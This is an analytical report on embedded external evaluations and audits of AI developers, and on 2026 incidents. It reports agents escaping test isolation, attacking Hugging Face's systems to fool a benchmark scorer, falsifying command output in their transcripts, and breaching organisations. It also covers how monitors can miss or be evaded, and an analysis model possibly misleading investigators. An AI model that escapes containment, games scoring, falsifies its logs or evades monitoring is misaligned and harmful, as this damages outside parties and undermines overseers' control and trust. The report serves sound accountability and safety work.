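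Nobody can test these assumptions by sending prompts to a model, because the monitoring software, the permission settings and the queue of unread alerts sit on the developer's systems. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, consider whether a developer could build a copy of those systems for evaluators to test remotely. Evaluators would find it hard to verify that the copy matched the original, and the copy would quickly go out of date because developers keep changing their models' tools and permissions.

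Figures from the developer are a poor substitute for checking from the inside. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, yet its agents' attack on Hugging Face went unnoticed because of a gap in that monitoring. The percentage may well have been accurate, but it doesn't show which traffic was missed, and a few hours of unmonitored activity can matter more than a large volume of routine code edits. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements.

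A developer can monitor nearly everything its agents do and still fail to stop most harmful actions. Suppose its monitors cover 95% of what the agents do and flag 80% of the harmful actions they cover, and staff review half of those flags in time to stop the action. Staff would stop only 38% of harmful actions. An evaluator with copies of the monitors could measure the 80% flag rate, but would have to look inside the company to check the other two figures, because they depend on how it routes its traffic and how busy its reviewers are.

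Permissions can fail without anyone noticing. A developer may bar agents from the internet during tests but still give them access through a set-up mistake. In 2026, models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had meant to isolate during tests reached the internet, and at Anthropic and Meta the cause was a set-up mistake.

Embedded assessments are meant to uncover such facts. Outsiders get roughly the same access to a developer's systems, documents and employees as its own risk staff have, usually while working in its offices. Government inspectors already do this in other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every plant, and American meat plants may not slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present.

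Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But a test shortly before release comes too late for a model that causes harm during training or that the company never releases.

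### Three weeks inside Anthropic

In March 2026, METR sent one employee to work inside Anthropic for three weeks and attack part of the software that monitors the company's own agents. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer. An Anthropic employee started the collaboration. METR's employee found several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. METR (2026) concluded that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6.

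The employee was standing in for a misbehaving model, so the findings don't show that a model could have done the same. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), monitors would have caught the employee almost immediately if they had also covered the employee's notes and brainstorming, which correspond to a model's written reasoning. METR therefore thinks current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitoring. This argument would no longer hold if models learned to plan without writing the plan down.

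In its published account of the exercise, METR doesn't mention any test of whether alerts reached the right people and led them to act, so the assumption about staff remained unchecked. METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report, and only some of METR's own staff received a redacted version, so everyone else has to rely on METR's judgment of how serious the weaknesses were.

METR and Redwood Research ran a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, apparently separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher. OpenAI accompanied them on site and gave them devices that never left the building. The researchers also found new weaknesses, and OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified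 the fixes, so the public has only OpenAI's assurance that its monitoring now works.

### A risk report on four companies

METR drew on the Anthropic exercise for a larger project, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which it published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission.

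Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, and unpublished information about how its staff used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report that disclosed only the confidential facts the companies had approved. It assessed each company over a fixed period, 16 February to 16 March, that was not tied to a model launch. METR can therefore repeat the exercise on a schedule and include models that only the developer's staff use.

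METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. On opportunity, it found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. The most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR thought monitoring this reasoning was likely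 to work.

METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected these findings to become much less reassuring within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

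METR showed that it was plausible for companies' internal agents to start a rogue deployment, though not that one had happened. A developer whose safety case assumed that its agents could not do this would now have to defend that assumption. METR's reassuring conclusion, about what the agents could not do, is harder to support because tests alone cannot set an upper limit on ability. METR also relied on the companies' own accounts and the absence of certain kinds of incident, so its conclusion depends partly on the companies having answered fully.

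METR acknowledged other limits. Any company could withdraw without public notice before it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

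No company had the right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on some of its earlier agreements. But METR said that its need for good relationships with the companies had still affected its judgement calls. It was slow to contest redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These choices probably did little damage to the overall conclusion. However, a customer or minister can't use the report to find out which of the four companies has the weakest monitoring, so the one with the most to fix faces no more public pressure than the others.

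### What the parties have to agree in advance

Charnock, who worked on the paper at the research organisation GovAI, and his colleagues propose a standard arrangement based on these pilots. They recommend that evaluators get the same access as the developer's staff who do similar risk assessments, or as its senior alignment researchers. This access would cover systems, people and documents, so that evaluators can check each against the others. For example, if a policy requires staff to review serious alerts within an hour, but an engineer says nobody reads the weekend's alerts until Monday, evaluators could check the times recorded in the alert queue. If evaluators ask for more, the developer should provide it or give a specific reason for refusing.

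Access to staff is the least predictable part. They may know about gaps that nobody has written down, but they may also censor themselves or move sensitive discussions where evaluators can't see them.

Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators to stay at a developer continuously rather than visit for a fixed period. Evaluators with three weeks may run out of time just as they find something, and their findings start to go out of date when they leave. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack grew from two planned days at OpenAI's offices to six. Evaluators who stay can test whether a repair worked. But they may also become too friendly with the people they assess, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that coworkers outside the embedded team review its findings from time to time.

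Where a permanent team isn't possible, they recommend regular visits, with extra ones after a serious incident or a major change. Unannounced visits would give the most accurate picture, but developers may need notice to arrange security and access. If the developer alone decides when to invite evaluators, it may do so mainly when it expects a good result.

The evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every quarter, with their evidence, their uncertainties and any recommendations that the developer has not yet carried out. The developer could correct errors and redact a narrow range of sensitive information, but not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Some agreements might include an exit clause that lets a developer block publication. Charnock and colleagues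 recognise that the clause could persuade reluctant companies to take part. But it would defeat much of the purpose, since developers would have most reason to use it when the findings were bad.

Serious findings would go first to a named senior employee accountable for the response. Unresolved findings would then go to the board or to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charnock and colleagues want particularly serious cases to reach a government body eventually, but they acknowledge that developers may not agree to this while assessments are voluntary.

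They don't examine what should trigger each step, although most disputes about escalation will be over whether a problem is serious enough or the developer's response is adequate. Suppose evaluators find that part of the monitoring is off and management promises to restore it next month. If their agreement refers only to "serious or unresolved" concerns, they won't know whether to go to the board today. In the March exercise, Anthropic fixed one problem within 24 hours of METR finding it, so nobody learned what METR could have done if Anthropic had refused.

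### Objections from developers, and the replies

Evaluators who work in a developer's office overhear conversations and see how engineers solve problems, and some of what they learn could help a competitor. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can restrict evaluators to company laptops, keep them away from unrelated work, and make them wait before joining a rival. In the US, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With rules like these, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an employee who can move directly to a competitor.

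The laptops and waiting periods address the worry about leaks, but they don't settle the dispute about what the public gets to read. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* points out that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. For example, a detail about training may be both commercially valuable and the reason a model has learned to hide its intentions.

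Developers also face legal risks, because a court can order a company to hand over an outside expert's report, as happened to Capital One after a data breach. A developer that invites scrutiny may thus create evidence against itself that it could have avoided by refusing. The concern is practical, since California sued OpenAI shortly before the company announced its assessors in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

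Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators warn the developer about any legal demand, where the law allows, and ask courts to keep sensitive material confidential. But they concede that developers will largely have to accept the risk of disclosure, because an assessment that could never reveal anything embarrassing would provide no assurance. I think a legal duty on every large developer would remove the unfairness, since no company could then gain by refusing.

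Assessments require money and staff time. In the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators' AI-assisted analysis alone used about $400,000 of computing services. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person would make each assessment quicker and cheaper to set up. The stronger argument for doing assessments is that incidents cost more. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack had slowed its model development and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

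The shortage of qualified evaluators is harder to solve. Organisations that embed staff at a developer may have to take them away from testing models before release. Charnock and colleagues reasonably expect demand to create more evaluators over time, but that doesn't help this year. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and tested OpenAI's models. If METR tends to miss a certain kind of problem, the checks on several leading companies may all miss it. Reuters reports that companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but make the shortage worse.

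### The September promises

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators even if its competitors did not. He promised a review team ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's risk staff. The evaluators would be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but it could not remove a finding because it disliked it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

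Two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would control their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to it. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports but said it normally redacts confidential information.

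### What Anthropic has put in place

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can dispute these publicly without revealing what they cover.

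Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Withholding the architecture could matter a great deal, because METR relied on information about models' architecture when it judged in the Frontier Risk Report that monitoring their reasoning was likely to work. That information indicated that the companies' best models could not reason at length without writing it down. If Anthropic changed the architecture so that a model could reason silently, an important assumption behind the company's monitoring would fail, and METR would need to know.

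According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. This exception is sensible, but Anthropic decides when it applies.

Clubic also reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it may weaken the remedy that Charnock and colleagues propose for evaluators who grow too close to a developer, because the team's co-workers can't check its findings closely without seeing the evidence.

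METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at this level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. For now, a favourable review from SecureBio is weaker evidence than it would be if Anthropic couldn't block an unfavourable one.

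### What OpenAI has put in place

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access. A second METR assessment will cover monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the computations inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it resembles outside technical help more than an independent check.

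The fourth organisation, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's control.
- Strong tests and mock attacks do not bring out attempts at subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
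- Overseers could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These claims could almost be the premises of a safety case, and OpenAI describes the assessments as complementing its own safety cases. Apollo can therefore challenge specific assumptions, using training data and monitoring records that testers outside the company would not see. One clear attempt at subversion in the records of internal use would disprove the third claim, while finding none would support it only to the extent that the records are complete.

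The rules on talking to staff are tighter. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. So an employee who wants to report that colleagues ignore alerts would have to accept OpenAI knowing about the conversation.

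Apollo also can't publish information from such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain its limits as an essential part of the agreement. The right is useful because it allows the public to learn of a refusal, although they would still not learn what the employee had said.

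In the same NPR report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He is right about the wording, because an employee can normally speak to a colleague without asking permission.

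The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Some findings, while the full report stays private |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Two people, three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, with redactions they could not independently disclose |
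| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six people, ongoing | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams, except customer data, legal material and model architecture | No veto, and METR can publicly dispute redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, in which Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

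The newer agreements are clearly better than the pilots on publication, but in every case the developer chose the evaluator and agreed the terms. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't pick its examiner or ask one to leave.

### Audits, and whose rules they apply

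An auditor can check whether a developer follows its own rules or whether those rules are good enough. If a company's policy allows 30 days to review each alert, the company could pass a compliance audit by always meeting that deadline, even though an agent can do damage in minutes. An audit that only checks compliance could recreate the problem that led regulators in other industries to adopt safety cases.

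In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors both verify a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The comparison with best practice helps only if best practice is good enough. That is doubtful, because outside evaluators found new weaknesses in the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that grade how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors at the lower levels can mainly draw conclusions about one system, while those at the higher levels examine the company's systems, processes and risks as a whole. METR's October arrangement at Anthropic looks closer to the second level than to the first, since METR has more unpublished information and can check some statements for itself. It could not reach the highest level while Anthropic decides whether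 METR sees the architecture, because that level requires auditors to be able to rule out significant deception.

In Illinois, SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include publishing a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. On this wording, which Charnock and colleagues quote, the auditor checks whether the developer has met the statute's requirements, but does not have to judge whether the approach in the framework would keep the risk acceptably low. Unlike under the voluntary arrangements, a developer cannot skip the audit in a bad year.

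The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September, also provides for outside scrutiny. Anthropic describes this commitment as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI describes it as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls". It is unclear from either description whether the outsiders would judge the controls against the company's own policy or an external standard. OpenAI says its four November agreements support this commitment, although their scopes differ widely.

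| Check | Does it test compliance with the developer's own rules? | Does it test whether those rules are good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Yes | Yes, against law and industry practice |
| Annual audit under Illinois' SB 315 | Only as far as the statute requires | No, on the quoted wording |
| Outside auditor under the White House accord | Unclear from the companies' descriptions | Unclear from the companies' descriptions |
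| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Not its main purpose | Indirectly, by estimating the risk that remains |
| Embedded assessment as Charnock and colleagues propose it | Yes | Yes, by trying to defeat the safeguards |

Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have final approval of the standards. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement to stop developers from seeking out a favourable auditor, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they assess. METR made a more modest proposal the day before Anthropic announced its arrangement, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on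 access. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo a month later allowed openness about redactions and limits, but not unrestricted private conversations with staff.

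## What investigators could learn after the 2026 incidents

An incident shows whether a developer's assumptions held in practice, but the developer owns most of the records that would explain why any of them failed. Developers assume that they can contain a model during a test, that their staff will notice if it escapes, and that they will promptly tell anyone affected. Three incidents in 2026 contradicted these assumptions.

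### How the Hugging Face break-in came to light

In July, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It had turned off some safeguards and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. The agents got out through a flaw in the internal service that supplied their software packages, found exposed login credentials online, and used them to break into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used website for sharing AI models and datasets.

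Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through the package service, and an OpenAI team sees forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which responders trace to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
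| 5 to 7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of the package service. It makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 9 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which detects them and cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 to 20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to the connection with Hugging Face |
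| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models did it |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Hugging Face initially investigated the intrusion alone. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system", and the company reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions. According to its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the actions came from logs on an outside server the agents had used, which staff matched with the company's own records. Hugging Face could see in detail what the attacker had done, but it did not know whose model it was.

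OpenAI didn't recognise the attack as its own when Hugging Face announced it. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. The alert two days later concerned a separate intrusion, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI would not have received that alert if the agents had stopped on 13 July.

OpenAI's staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and, in its own investigation, had found the same account and an OpenAI hostname. Confirming the match took evidence from both companies.

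During the attack, the assumption that the agents were contained proved false twice. OpenAI blocked the first escape route by 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July, but by 8 July agents had found another. Throughout, the agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach a shared service that had one, so a safety case would have had to show that this service was secure too.

The monitoring failure is more worrying because the software did raise an alert on 27 June. Responders correctly worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network, but the on-call staff let the run continue. Even after the outage in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks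 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### Six days on site

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises. They had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed to the behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the investigators' understanding changed as OpenAI gave them more records.

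OpenAI had planned for two days. It first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, each recording everything one agent did and its raw written reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more and got about 200 further transcripts. They also received all 1.2 million message-board entries, but only late on the last day. In their draft of 1 August, they said they could not draw confident conclusions.

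On a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators tested whether their transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three of them in their transcripts. OpenAI searched harder and found six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the investigators' transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which seems a reasonable method but missed most of the activity.

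OpenAI then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the set included every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board. The investigators again drew 100 messages at random. They found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more, and failed to trace one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. With one miss in 100, up to about 4.7% could be missing at 95% confidence, so "over 95%" is about as much as the sample alone can support.

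This check is probably the most useful part of the report for future investigators. An outsider usually can't tell whether a developer has handed over everything relevant. Here the messages and the transcripts came from two different systems, so the investigators could use one to measure the gaps in the other. The additional records also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, and that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent.

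### How many agents took part, and why

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale to the public.

In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. In many of the tasks, the flaw does not give access to the flag, so an honest agent has to fail. Within hours of setting up the board, agents with such tasks had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they had read the benchmark's published description and believed that an automated scorer would check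 their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without using the specified flaw.

Agents therefore began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and several hundred of them worked together. Some volunteered to wreck their own runs so others could learn from the result. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records showing how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had got the flag, so the agents could have submitted their computed flags on 9 July and passed. The attack resulted from a mistaken belief about the test, and nobody could have discovered this from Hugging Face's logs.

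The findings are also relevant to safety cases that rely on some copies of a model to restrain or report others. The investigators looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was outside their task. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

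### What the investigators could not do

Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had written, but they could not test whether the model would still have attacked if every task had been solvable, or if its instructions had told it to stay off outside systems. Their explanation of the motive therefore rests on the agents' written reasoning.

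The three investigators had no direct access to the data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset. The transcripts ran to many millions of tokens each, far too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

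GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to side with the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first had been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the submission. The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, since the same model had taken part in the attack. A second analysis with another developer's model would have been an obvious check, but that model would have had to read OpenAI's confidential transcripts.

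The agreed scope ruled out more than the technical limits did. It excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound, and whether its repairs would be enough. The investigators could look at events from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all their records dated from 7 July or later. They saw only one transcript from before the repairs of early July. As a result, no outsiders except advisers hired by OpenAI are known to have examined the 27 June decision to let the run continue. That decision matters most for testing the assumption that staff act on alerts.

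OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the research model had been trained and used. The investigators said that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they indicated otherwise. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their judgement calls.

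Commenters on the online forum LessWrong argued over these terms under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One thought that no other industry would call such a report independent, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for data they lacked. Both are right. OpenAI was generous with records inside the scope, which made the findings about the agents much stronger, but most of the questions it excluded were about OpenAI itself.

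### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and the investigators disagree about the motive for the attack. OpenAI's report describes it as an attempt to find or steal the tasks' solutions. Fortune (2026) had given the same explanation in July, based on Hugging Face's report. Wijk and colleagues think learning about the scorer mattered more, since many agents already had the flags and were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

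The investigators' account is better supported because it explains why agents that already had the flag kept going. It also requires a different remedy. OpenAI could mostly solve the problem by keeping answers out of reach if the agents were trying to get them. But if the agents were trying to fool whatever was judging them, models could do the same in any task where they predict that their work will be checked, including the tests that safety cases rely on.

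The two reports also seem to conflict over tampering. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate the record of an agent's actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their total, in which an agent had made a command return false output. In one, the agent appears to print the word "REAL" and gets back "SPOOFTEST".

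Both statements may be true. The agents apparently never edited the log, but they could make it record something that hadn't happened. A false entry misleads a monitor that relies on the log as much as an edited one would. The falsifications that the investigators found were small, obvious tests that the agents had to take visible steps to set up, and more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

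The number of impossible tasks is also uncertain. The investigators cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever given a correct answer on 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. If the creators are right, models have been passing some tasks that cannot be solved as intended, perhaps by cheating. But their estimate may be too high. The gap matters beyond this incident because OpenAI uses such scores to judge how capable its models are.

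Hugging Face's account differs mostly because the company could observe the incident only from its own side. It saw one "agent system" and could not have counted 700 participants. An employee who worked on its report told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving fairly cautiously. The transcripts support this up to a point, since the agents had no apparent wish to do damage. But they also show that the agents knew they were out of bounds and went ahead, which someone reading only server logs would not see.

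No outsider has tested OpenAI's most reassuring claims. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, and that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the software and instructions that customers get. Wijk and colleagues thought the switched-off classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions, but assessing this was outside their scope. OpenAI calls some of the experiments behind its claims preliminary. The experiments also provide little evidence about internal testing, where OpenAI had deliberately turned such safeguards off.

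### Anthropic's search of its past test runs

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 past test runs and found three break-ins that had gone unnoticed. Its models had entered the systems of real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests dated back to April. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

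Anthropic had the records of these break-ins all along, but nobody had examined them in a way that revealed what had happened. This contradicts the assumption that a developer would notice if a test went wrong, at least when nobody is watching the test live. It also weakens the argument, common in safety discussions, that a model is probably safe because no serious incident has come to light. The strength of that argument depends on how thoroughly the developer has searched, so a developer that reports no break-ins but has never searched its old runs has provided very little evidence of safety.

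Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the break-ins. If each break-in fell within a single run, a reviewer who read 1,000 of the 141,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have had to read about 89,000. An outside investigator therefore needs to be able to search every run automatically or to know from another source where to look.

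An automated search can miss things too. During the Hugging Face investigation, a first search for deception missed the falsified commands, and a later search designed to find them still missed several, including some by the agent that had started the message board. There were therefore at least three break-ins in Anthropic's runs. Anthropic deserves credit for searching and for publishing the result, but it designed the search itself. To find out how much the search could have missed, an outsider would need to plant known break-ins among the records and see how many it found.

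### The Medicare files and the question of notice

In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident contradicts the assumption that developers will give prompt notice. The Australian government needed to hear from OpenAI quickly because only the government could work out whose information was in the files and whether anyone had to be warned. OpenAI had to answer for the incident at a hearing in October.

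To judge whether a developer gave prompt notice, an investigator needs to know when the developer learned of the incident and when it told the people affected. Those people can show when they were told, because they have the message. The date the developer learned of the incident can be harder to establish. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not appreciate this in early July. A company in that position could honestly give two different dates for when it "knew".

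How promptly OpenAI appears to have acted depends on the starting date. It told Hugging Face the day after the alert of 19 July, which was quick, but it had already missed a chance to prevent the attack altogether on 27 June, when staff could have stopped the earlier run. A safety case that promises prompt notice should therefore define when the notice period begins. The safest choice is when a member of staff first reads an alert, whether or not that person understands it. Investigators can establish that time only from the company's alert records and internal messages.

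### The evidence an investigator needs

METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The 2026 incidents give a fairly concrete idea of what those researchers would need to receive.

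- Preserved logs. Someone has to copy them early and keep them where the agents can't reach them. OpenAI saved the contents of the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access to the system that held it, so the investigators could not exclude late changes. The June messages are a puzzle. OpenAI told the investigators that its switch to a fresh copy of the package service had erased them, yet its own report says that it preserved the old copy's storage. If so, they may still exist. Logs should also record the time of every action. The investigators' transcripts did not, and although their reconstructed times were usually accurate to within seconds, the worst was about nine hours off.

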